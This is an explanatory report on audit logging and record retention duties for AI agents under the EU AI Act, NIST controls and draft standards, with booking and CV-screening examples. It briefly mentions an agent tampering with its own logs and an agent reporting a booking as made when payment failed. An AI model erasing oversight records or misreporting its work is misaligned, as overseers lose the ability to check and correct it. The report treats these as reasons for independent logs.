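# Audit Logging and Record-Keeping Duties for Deployed AI Systems

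## Events, logs and the parties responsible for them

Audit logging means automatically recording what a computer system does, in a form that someone can examine later. Security staff have long used these records to investigate break-ins and trace faults. Several bodies of law now require them for AI systems or the systems in which AI runs. From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act will require high-risk systems (those in the categories subject to the Act's strictest product requirements) to be capable of automatic logging. The US health privacy rules known as HIPAA already require hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, whether or not those systems use AI. Securities trading, medicines, automated driving and hiring have their own rules.

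Audit logging has become more pressing as companies hand whole tasks to AI. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of 90 studies, cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of AI agents within two years. Only 21% said they had a mature way of governing them.

### Events, logs and trails

An event is something that happens in or to a system and that software can record with a timestamp, such as an input arriving, the system producing an output or a person overriding a recommendation. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define an event as "an observable occurrence in a computing asset". CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging released for comment in May 2026, instead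 describes events in terms of change. Its examples include a new sensor reading, an alarm, a drop in prediction accuracy and a change in security status.

CEN, the European standards committee, also counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event. If a nurse is supposed to confirm an alert and nobody does, ordinary software has nothing to record, but the missing confirmation may be what an investigator is looking for.

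A log is a time-ordered set of entries, each describing one event, which software writes automatically as events occur. An audit trail links logs so that a reviewer can follow who or what did something, when, and to which data. The NIST glossary draws the line at sufficiency. Its entry for *audit log* asks only for a chronological record of system activities, while the entry for *audit trail* asks for enough to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from beginning to result. A heap of entries that nobody can connect is therefore a log and fails as a trail. (Usage is looser than the glossary. The US health department, in HHS's *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), mostly mentions the two in one breath.)

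Traceability is the degree to which someone can reconstruct a system's past operation from its records. CEN uses the word more specifically under Article 12. The automatic logs must support an account good enough for an authority, or the company that made the system, to verify that the system was still working as the version that went on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose.

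### Models, agents and the software around them

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or send a payment. An agent is a language model working in a loop that lets it take actions through software tools, and every step in that loop is an event that someone could log.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model builds a prompt from the user's request and other text, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or produces a tool call. A tool call is a request to run software, such as a database query or a shell command (an instruction to the operating system). The surrounding software carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds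 of tool calls.

The software surrounding the model is called the harness. The model only writes requests, and the harness carries them out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness's job in much the same way, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. This division of labour matters for record-keeping because the harness is ordinary software that handles each call and result, so it can record them.

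The context window is the text a model can read at one time, including its own output. Its maximum size is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and the model continues from there. The system prompt contains the deploying company's standing instructions, which the model reads along with the user's input. In Codex, every message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, and the system and developer roles both outrank the user role.

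### One entry, field by field

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that books flights. An invented entry from its log might look like this:

```
time            2026-11-12T14:30:07.214Z
actor           booking-agent-07, session 5c1e, for customer 48213
action          tool call: create_reservation
object          Lisbon to Oslo, 3 December 2026, one adult
result          failure: payment declined
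system version  agent software 2.1.0
                model requested: example-large
                model reported:  example-large-2026-10
```

The time runs to the millisecond, and the final Z marks Coordinated Universal Time, so a reviewer can line up logs from several machines without guessing at time zones. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a one-person proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not a standard, recommends millisecond precision. It also forbids giving an entry an earlier time than the one before it in the same session.

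The actor field identifies the agent and the person it was acting for. The session number links this entry to the others from the same run.

Action and object together describe what the agent tried to do, and to what. Designers disagree about how much detail to record here. Wang and colleagues count a logging method as recording inputs and results only if it keeps more than identifiers, times and status. Sharif's format deliberately stores a hash of the content, a short fingerprint computed from the data, instead of the content itself. A reviewer can check the original booking request against the hash, but learns very little from the hash alone. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, also favours hashing, to keep the log auditable while holding less personal data.

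Sharif allows five values for the result: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. "Denied" means that a policy or permission check blocked the action, and "escalated" means that the action went to a human or to an agent with more authority.

The system version is the easiest field to forget. If the agent began to behave differently in November, an investigator would first need to know whether the software or the model had changed. The model's name may not show this, since a company can request the same name twice and get different models. TRACE, the research tool described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), therefore records both the name the harness requested and the name returned.

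Most of these fields are older than AI agents. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces NIST's catalogue of logging controls in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. The catalogue requires each log entry to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. The list doesn't include software version, but an organisation may add its own fields, and it probably should add this one for a system whose behaviour can shift with a model update.

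A single log entry seldom establishes what happened, so much of the design work goes into linking entries. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* connects the session, the agent's current plan, the tool call and the credential that permitted it. An investigator could then find which calls in a session used a particular credential after the plan had changed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), on agents that work with little supervision, recommends also recording the initial request, the policy in force, the data touched and any escalation. It also recommends keeping the record minimal enough to protect privacy, which is in tension with recording these details.

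### What a log is easily confused with

Technical documentation, which the developer writes before release, describes how a system was designed, built and tested. CEN's draft covers it in a separate chapter from record-keeping. The separation makes sense because the booking agent's documentation could explain exactly how the agent should handle a declined card but would contain nothing about customer 48213.

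A chat history shown to a user is closer to a log, but it leaves out too much to serve as one, since it contains only the user's messages and the replies. TRACE records the system prompt, the complete context that the harness assembled before each call to the model, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to the files in the workspace. A researcher can then look up what the agent was given instead of inferring it from the answer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that different readers need different views of the same record. Users should see the consequential steps and the current state. Auditors need policy versions, the scope of each credential, the versions of the model and harness, and any human overrides. Engineers also use the word "transcript", by which Anthropic means the complete record of a test run, including tool calls and intermediate results. Such a transcript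 can serve as a log if the harness saves it.

Some records are summaries that a person or system writes after the events. Every turn in Codex ends with a message from the model such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the shortened version that stands in for a long conversation is also a summary. Summaries are useful because they let readers check simple facts without going through hundreds of log entries. They are harmless when they accompany the log, but not when they replace it. NIST's catalogue expects organisations to produce reports from their logs, but requires the reporting tool to preserve the original content and time order of the entries.

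### Capture, integrity, retention, examination

Suppose the customer complains in March about the booking that failed in November. The log will help only if the harness wrote the entry (capture), nobody has altered it since (integrity), the company still has it (retention), and somebody reads it (examination). A law can require any one of these without requiring the others.

NIST's catalogue keeps them apart, with controls for each:

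- For capture, the organisation chooses which types of event to log, explains why they would be adequate for investigating an incident, and generates the entries. It must also raise an alert when logging fails. An optional control goes as far as shutting the system down.
- For integrity, it protects both the entries and the logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Stricter options include storing the log on a physically separate system and using cryptography to make it tamper-evident, so that a later change shows.
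- For retention, it keeps the entries for a set period. The catalogue leaves the length of that period blank, for the organisation to fill in.
- For examination, it reviews the entries at regular intervals for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity and reports what it finds.

FedRAMP requires the basic version of all four for each of its three classes of cloud service, but requires the separate storage and the cryptography only for the strictest class.

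The traditional threat to log integrity is an intruder or dishonest employee who deletes the evidence. An agent with broad access to a company's computers might be able to do the same, either through a fault or because an attacker has taken control of it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

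Few laws impose the full set of duties in one place. Article 12 covers only capture, meaning what a system must be able to record, and other parts of the Act deal with keeping the logs. The HIPAA provision on audit controls covers capture and examination, since it requires mechanisms that "record and examine" activity, but HHS points out that it does not specify what information to collect or how often to review it. A company can therefore comply with one regime while holding records that would fall short under another. A regulator learns little from a company's statement that it keeps logs unless the company also says which events it logs, how long it keeps the records, and who reviews them.

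### Providers and deployers

The EU AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers, which the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for a personal, non-professional activity.

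One company can be both. If the travel company builds its booking agent on a model that it licenses from an AI laboratory, and runs the agent under its own brand, it is the provider of the system and also its deployer. The laboratory is the provider of the underlying model. If the travel company had bought a finished agent from a software firm and left the firm's name on it, the software firm would be the provider and the travel company only the deployer. The customer planning a holiday is neither. (A flight-booking agent would hardly count as high-risk, so Article 12 would not apply to it. The roles work the same way for software that screens job applicants, which can.)

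The split between provider and deployer matters for logs because the provider decides what the system can log, but the entries are stored wherever the system runs, often on the deployer's machines. CEN lists both the provider's monitoring of a product after sale and the deployer's monitoring of daily operation among the purposes of logging.

### The question of the model's own account

All of this costs money, takes up storage and creates new collections of personal data. The agent already produces a free, plain-language account of its work at the end of every turn, and that account can include reasons, which a bare list of tool calls does not. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that even detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence for the conclusions people want to draw from them.

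Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may end its work with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the invented case above, there is no reservation because the payment failed at 14:30, and the log entry records that failure whatever the agent tells the customer. One could reply that such a message is an error, that better models will make fewer of them, and that a sufficiently accurate model would make the separate record redundant.

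## What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be able to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. It makes no exception for an accurate model or for a system that describes its own work reliably. The article has three short paragraphs, and most of the difficulty in applying it comes from how little they specify.

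### A capability to record

Article 12(1) is a design requirement because it concerns what a system can do. It falls on the provider because Article 16(a) makes providers responsible for compliance with this part of the Act, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes. Compliance with Article 12(1) depends on whether the product has a logging function, regardless of whether the product makes mistakes or any customer opens the log. Articles 19 and 26(6) deal separately with keeping the log entries.

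Article 12 does not limit the logging duty to what is technically feasible, though its word "technically" can be misread that way. A provider that finds logging expensive or awkward still has to build it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling agents while they run, misreads the duty as one to generate logs as far as is technically feasible.

CEN's draft standard defines "automatic" as functioning without human intervention under specified conditions. A recruiter's written summary of the week's decisions may be useful, but it won't satisfy Article 12. "Lifetime" is less clear. CEN's draft uses "life cycle", which runs from inception to retirement and includes field tests before release, whereas a narrower reading would begin when the product goes on sale. On either reading, a provider can't drop the logging function from a later version.

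### Purposes in place of a list

Article 12(2) requires a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. It specifies what the records must be useful for, without listing the events to record.

One purpose of the logs is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk. The phrase "present a risk" comes from EU product safety law, where it means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. For AI systems, CEN's draft counts only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. That still covers many cases, such as a hiring tool that marks down applicants of one sex.

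The same clause covers situations that may lead to a substantial modification. According to the annotated text of *Article 12*, the Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

Logs must also help the provider with post-market monitoring, its duty under Article 72 to track how the product performs after sale. Finally, they must help the deployer meet its duty under Article 26(5) to monitor the system in operation. The two may need different information from the same log. For example, an employer using a hiring tool wants to know that something went wrong this morning, while the provider wants to know whether other employers have the same problem.

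A provider therefore has to identify what could go wrong, then determine which events would reveal it. This approach suits a law that covers both exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery, since hardly any fixed list of events would fit both. But two competent providers of nearly identical products could choose different events to record, and a regulator would find little in the Article for judging either choice.

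### The exception: remote biometric identification

Article 12 is specific about one kind of system. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing something like a face or a voice with a reference database. The third paragraph sets a minimum for what these systems must be able to record:

- when each use started and ended, by date and time
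- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item connects to Article 14(5), which normally requires two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

The third paragraph requires the system to record input data only when a search has led to a match. If a camera system fails to recognise a wanted person who walks past, there is no match, so the system doesn't have to record the image. An investigator studying missed identifications would have such images only if the provider had chosen to log more than the paragraph requires. On the other hand, a duty to record every input would mean storing the face of everybody who passed the camera.

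"Each use" is also open to interpretation. CEN's draft defines operational use as a continuous period during which the system is active and performing identification. Under that definition, a station camera that ran without interruption for a month might generate only one start time and one end time.

### Which systems are high-risk

A system can become high-risk by two routes, which the Commission explained in draft guidelines in May 2026. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) summarises them.

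The product route depends on Annex I of the Act, which lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI must be a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of one, and it must require a third-party conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, tightened the definition of a safety component. Its recitals exclude functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance. The amending law also took machinery out of the main group of Annex I products. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including logging, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

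The other route is Annex III, which lists uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives examples that include recruitment, credit assessment, life and health insurance pricing, education, law enforcement and migration. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, a system in one of these fields isn't automatically high-risk. The Act exempts a system that does not materially influence the decision and that does at least one of the following:

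- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

Providers assess for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption, but they must document the assessment and register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

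Classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would judge that purpose by how the provider presents the product as a whole, including in its sales material. If the provider markets an assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, even if the terms of service forbid them.

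### When the duty starts

Article 12 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through Annex I. The European Union said it did this because technical standards and national authorities were late. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500 warns companies against planning for a further extension if the standards are late again.

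For a system already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals apply this test to the type and model, so one lawful sale before that date covers later copies of the same design. A firm that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could in principle go on selling it for years without a logging function, though in practice few AI products go unchanged for that long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

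The amended Act also tells the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 12. The Commission appears not to have published these by early December 2026. The May draft covers only classification, and Bollard and colleagues say guidance on the obligations themselves is still to come. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission extended the consultation on that draft to 23 July and aimed to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Related guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, does have a deadline of 2 September 2027, three months before providers of Annex III systems need it.

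### What the text leaves out

Except for remote biometric identification systems, Article 12 does not list the events to log or the fields each entry must contain. The NIST catalogue, by contrast, specifies what every entry must establish. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), an automated tool for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, checks logs for fields it calls "mandatory": system identifier, timestamp, input reference, output, operator identifier and risk flags. These fields are sensible, but they come from the tool rather than the Act. A provider could comply with Article 12 without recording risk flags, or could record every field and still fail to comply because it had not logged the relevant events.

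Article 12 doesn't set a format either, so the provider may choose almost any, as long as it explains how to read the logs. The closest thing to a rule on format is in Article 13, which requires providers to give deployers the information they need to oversee the system and interpret its output. The instructions for use must, where relevant, describe the mechanisms that let the deployer collect, store and interpret the logs. For example, if an employer finds "status 4" beside a rejected applicant's number, the instructions should make it possible to work out what that means.

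The most surprising omission is any explicit demand for tamper evidence.

Article 15, which requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the obvious place to look for one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* summarises it as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's behaviour through adversarial manipulation. That would help in some cases. If an intruder exploits a flaw in a hiring tool to make it skip log entries, the attack has changed the system's behaviour, and a provider that left the flaw open may well have breached Article 15.

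But suppose an administrator at the employer uses a valid password to delete last November's entries. The tool behaves exactly as it did before. The entries may not even have been in the tool's own storage, since according to a draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), logging components and log storage are not necessarily part of the AI system. The more separate they are from the system, the harder it is to apply an article about the system's cybersecurity to them. Resisting an attack is also different from being able to detect one later, so good access controls might satisfy Article 15 and still leave the employer unable to show a court that an entry is the original.

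Article 15 therefore seems to cover part of the gap, and a regulator might try to interpret it more broadly. A provider can voluntarily close the rest, for instance with a hash chain, which links each log entry to the one before it so that later changes can be detected.

### Two standards, still in draft

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Companies care about these standards because a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show in some other way that its system complies.

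The two draft standards on logging are the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, from CEN. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a deliberate division of labour between them under a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification, which prEN 18229-1 builds on and adapts to the Act. prEN 18229-1 also includes the annex that can lead to the presumption of conformity, which maps the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. A provider will need both documents, because prEN 18229-1 cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a document whose content forms part of its own requirements.

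The ISO/IEC draft groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- Operation covers software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests.
- Automated monitoring covers adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs from outside the system's intended domain, and model drift (a change in the model's performance over time).
- Human oversight covers manual interventions and audits.

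An entry can contain a timestamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the content and its severity. A separate clause distinguishes required from recommended information.

Both drafts do more than replace the Article's open wording with a checklist. The ISO/IEC draft uses risk to decide which events a system should detect and which of those it should log, and the technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria. This helps regulators, who can at least ask to see the reasoning. The CEN draft groups its events under the Article's own purposes, with a summary table, and adds a scale of traceability levels. For example, where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

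The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to identify their integrity and confidentiality requirements and to protect the information, but lets them choose how. It says logging "can" include checking the data for tampering, but in standards "can" describes a possibility and does not create a duty. CEN's draft has a clause on log protection, grouped with privacy and life-cycle coverage. It defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which does not require tamper evidence.

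Both standards are late. CEN and its sister body CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the full set of standards the Commission had requested. Smith reports that by June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and CEN's logging draft had gone out for public comment, a stage called enquiry. The forecast publication date for the European draft in the standards catalogue is 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III deadline. As of October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared. A provider now designing a product for sale in 2028 has to work from drafts.

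### A CV-screening assistant

An invented example shows how much judgement this leaves. A software firm builds a CV-screening assistant on a general-purpose language model licensed from a laboratory, and sells the assistant to employers under its own name. A recruiter uploads 340 applications for a job in logistics, and the assistant scores and ranks them. The recruiter notices that nearly everyone near the top went to one of two universities, tells the assistant to give more weight to experience, and gets a second ranking. The recruiter thinks this one looks better and interviews its top ten candidates.

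The assistant is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and the draft guidelines include automated ranking tools. The exemptions probably don't apply. According to Bollard and colleagues, a system that ranks its input is unlikely to be performing a narrow procedural task, and scoring people on their suitability for a job looks very much like profiling. The recruiter's involvement doesn't change the intended purpose. The software firm is the provider, so it must build the logging function.

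Nobody has published an official list of events for such a product. Working back from the purposes in Article 12, with the ISO/IEC triggers as a guide, a reasonable list might begin like this:

| Event | Why it is relevant | Closest trigger in the ISO/IEC draft |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter submits applications and selection criteria | Later readers need it to make sense of any ranking | User request |
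| Assistant returns a ranking | Risk of discrimination; both kinds of monitoring | User request outcome |
| Assistant cannot read an application | An applicant may drop out unseen | Software error or outlier input |
| Bias check raises an alert | Risk to fundamental rights | Unwanted bias detection |
| Recruiter rejects, reorders or accepts a ranking | Both kinds of monitoring; possible sign of risk | Human oversight |
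| Provider changes the model or its standing instructions | Possible substantial modification | None listed, but CEN has a clause for it |

The last row is awkward for anyone building on another company's model, because the laboratory can update the model without changing its name. If the software firm did not plan for updates in its conformity assessment, an update that affects compliance is a substantial modification of the assistant, even though the laboratory made it. The firm might not notice the change unless it logs the model version behind each response.

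The rejected first ranking is an event under CEN's definition, which includes any change of state, and so is the recruiter's decision to reject it. But a system doesn't have to record every event, so whether it must record the ranking depends on whether the ranking is relevant to the purposes in Article 12.

The case for logging the rejected ranking seems stronger than the case against it. One can argue that it needn't be logged because the recruiter threw it away, so no applicant lost an interview because of it. But the tilt towards two universities could be a sign of unlawful discrimination, and it appears most clearly in the rejected draft. If the log contained only the accepted ranking, the product would appear to have worked well, when in fact a person had to correct it. If recruiters at other companies are making the same correction, the provider needs to know. The ISO/IEC draft also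 supports logging it, since it gives a user override as an example of an event type.

The answer is less certain when the recruiter never sees the draft. Suppose the harness requests a ranking from the model, finds that twelve applicants are missing, discards the result and requests another. That is still a fault, and the harness should at least record the failed check and the second attempt. Now suppose the model writes one order in its reasoning and then gives a different one, so that the harness receives both in a single response. It is hard to call the first order a separate event, although the provider still has to decide whether to keep the reasoning.

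A log of the ranking could list the applicant numbers with their scores, the criteria and the model version, without copying the 340 CVs. A reviewer could reconstruct what happened from that log if the employer still had the applications.

### Failures between the person and the system

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough for Article 12 when people and a high-risk system share the work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over roles, poor delegation, or nominal oversight that nobody exercises. If an assistant ranks job applications, for example, even a complete record of its rankings might not show that the recruiter believed it had only sorted the applications, while the hiring manager believed the recruiter had read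 them.

The paper also proposes a minimum set of things to record: transfers of authority, the system's declared role and the role it played in practice, points at which a person was supposed to check the work, attempts to repair misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision. It applies the scheme to a synthetic hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. These examples can show that the scheme captures failures that ordinary logs miss, but not how common such failures are.

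The argument probably reads too much into Article 12. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), on what agents' records can prove, allows that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and finds a firmer basis for demanding richer records in Article 14, on human oversight. *Agentic process evidence* also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. The argument's practical point still holds under Article 14. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* accepts that a log can meet the letter of the recording duty and still be useless for showing whether effective oversight was possible. Article 12 also mentions the deployer's monitoring, so an employer could fairly complain about a log that never showed whether anyone had opened the lowest-ranked applications.

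The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed an open-source tool to trace its calls to language models. The tool helped developers diagnose errors and covered much of what Article 12 requires, but it recorded activity by customer organisation, not by individual user. Identifying the person who had reviewed a result would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have raised data privacy conflicts. The paper treats this as a gap under the rule that logs must identify the people who verify results. That rule applies only to remote biometric identification, so a maker of hiring software would have to decide from Article 12's general purposes for logging whether it needs to record the names.

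For the CV assistant, some of the proposed records are easy to produce. The software already handles the click that accepts a ranking, so it can log who clicked and when. Recording the role the assistant "really" played is harder, because someone has to interpret the evidence first. Detailed records of how long each recruiter spent on each applicant would also amount to surveillance of the recruiters. A sensible provider might log the handovers and decisions and leave the interpretation to whoever investigates.

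According to the ISO/IEC draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and CEN's draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Starting with a few event types and adding more later is therefore defensible, though an applicant who complains about a ranking from March won't benefit from an event type added in June.

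## How long logs must be kept, by whom, and how privacy law limits them

An applicant who complains in the autumn about a ranking from March needs someone to have kept the log entries from March. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do so. Article 12 doesn't include this duty. Both duties take effect with the other high-risk duties, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists as postponed to 2027 and 2028.

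### Six months or longer

*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, "to the extent such logs are under their control". The retention period must suit the system's intended purpose and last at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, gives deployers the same duty in nearly the same words, with the same minimum and exception.

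Six months is therefore the shortest period a company can normally choose, and the system's intended purpose may require a longer one. If an employer uses the CV-screening assistant once a year for its graduate intake and deletes the logs after six months, nobody can compare this year's rankings with last year's to see whether the tool has begun to favour one group. The shortest period that employer could defend seems to be somewhat over a year. The Act gives no formula for choosing the period, so a company would be wise to record its reasons.

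Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The natural reading is that each entry must be kept for at least six months after the system writes it, so the company always holds at least the last six months of logs. Article 26 does not set a longer minimum for public authorities, although some online summaries of the Act mention one year.

If EU financial services law already regulates the internal governance of a bank, insurer or other financial institution, the institution must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires, whether it is a provider or a deployer. The paragraphs on financial institutions don't repeat the six-month minimum, so the retention period presumably comes from the financial rules, which often require several years. The duty depends on the type of company, not on what the system does. Read literally, it covers a bank's CV-screening tool as well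 as its credit-scoring model, although financial record-keeping rules were probably not written with job applications in mind.

Providers must keep the documentation about a system for much longer than its logs. activeMind.legal's *Article 18* requires them to keep it until ten years after the system went on the market or into service. The requirement covers the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, the EU declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside certification bodies, but not logs. In year eight, an authority could read how the provider had designed the CV assistant but might find no record of any ranking it had produced. The difference makes some sense, since technical documentation describes a product and contains little about individuals, while logs grow with every use and may contain a great deal about them.

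### Monitoring, incidents and inspections

Other duties in the Act depend on the logs still existing. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation based on the provider's instructions. A deployer that has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk must stop using it. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products on sale), without undue delay. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

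Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as serious incidents. Breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also count, so a hiring tool could cause a serious incident by discriminating unlawfully.

Discrimination is harder to notice than a death because it often becomes visible only across many decisions. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen gives the example of a hiring filter that starts to reject candidates from one geographic area, a change that may go unnoticed without logs. Logs that cover only a short period may also contain too few decisions to reveal bias. An employer that fills two posts a month, with ten applicants for each, will have only 120 applications on record after six months.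 If a handful of those came from the area in question, the employer probably couldn't tell bias from chance.

Here too, financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. The provision refers only to monitoring, so they still seem to have to report serious incidents under the Act.

Authorities also depend on logs being kept. Article 21 requires a provider to give an authority access to the automatic logs upon a reasoned request, again only to the extent the provider controls them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). Deployers have no equivalent rule about logs, but Article 26(12) requires them to cooperate with any action an authority takes in relation to the system.

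Article 21 gives authorities access to existing logs but does not require the provider to keep anything extra. An authority that asks in month seven may therefore find that the provider has lawfully deleted the entries it wanted. The article also does not expressly prohibit routine deletion after a request arrives, though a provider that let its software keep deleting logs would struggle to argue that it had cooperated. Article 73, on serious incidents, comes closest to imposing a duty to preserve evidence. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It is doubtful, however, that deleting logs counts as altering the system.

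Many deployers may not be ready to meet these duties. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations, where staff tended to assume that evidence was the vendor's job. Most mid-sized companies had retention policies, but they often couldn't show that the policies covered the AI systems in question or that anybody knew how to retrieve the logs. The sample is small, and the organisations were all clients of one consultant, who has an interest in finding gaps. Still, relying on the vendor is an easy mistake to make when the logs are on somebody else's servers.

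### When the vendor holds the logs

Suppose the software firm runs its CV-screening assistant as a web service that recruiters at the employer use through a browser. The firm's servers run the harness, which sends each request through an API to a model on the laboratory's servers. The employer is the deployer, but it has never stored a log entry, so its duties under Article 26(6) are not obvious.

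Whether the employer must keep the logs depends on the meaning of "control", which the Act doesn't define. If control means physical possession, the employer has no duty to keep them. If it includes the power to obtain a copy or to set how long entries are kept, an employer with an export button or a retention setting controls the logs wherever they are stored.

The broader meaning seems better, because under the narrow one a deployer could avoid the duty by renting software instead of installing it. But even the broader meaning does not cover entries that the vendor refuses to hand over. An employer can't keep those, and the words "to the extent" are presumably there so that the law does not require the impossible.

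Control over retention can vary even between one vendor's products. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, decide how long OpenAI keeps their content. For API customers, OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. Some business customers have a "Zero Data Retention" arrangement, under which OpenAI never logs inputs and outputs. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) stated that API customers generally control the retention of their own records.

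A software firm that relied on the laboratory's 30-day log as its Article 12 record would fall about five months short of the six-month minimum, and it would have no record if the laboratory retained nothing. Article 19 applies to the provider of the high-risk system, which is the software firm, so the laboratory would not be in breach in either case. The firm needs its own harness to write the entries.

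| Party | Role | What it can log | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Deployer | Whatever it exports from the service | On the broader reading, any of the system's logs that it can export or set a retention period for |
| Software firm | Provider | Requests, rankings and recruiters' clicks that pass through the harness | The system's logs on its servers, for at least six months |
| Laboratory | Supplier of the model | Inputs to the model and its outputs | Nothing under Article 19 or 26(6) |

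An employer that controls no logs still has to monitor the system, because Article 26(5) has no exception for logs that are out of reach. It could comply with the retention duty by having nothing to retain, and then find itself unable to investigate a complaint. The contract with the software firm should close that gap. At a minimum, the employer would want these terms:

- The firm keeps the logs for the period that the employer has chosen, even if its usual deletion schedule is shorter.
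- The employer can search and export entries itself, or receives them within days. Reporting an incident "immediately" is difficult if the vendor takes a month to answer.
- The firm suspends deletion when the employer tells it about an incident, a complaint or a request from an authority.
- The firm returns the logs when the contract ends, before it deletes its copies.

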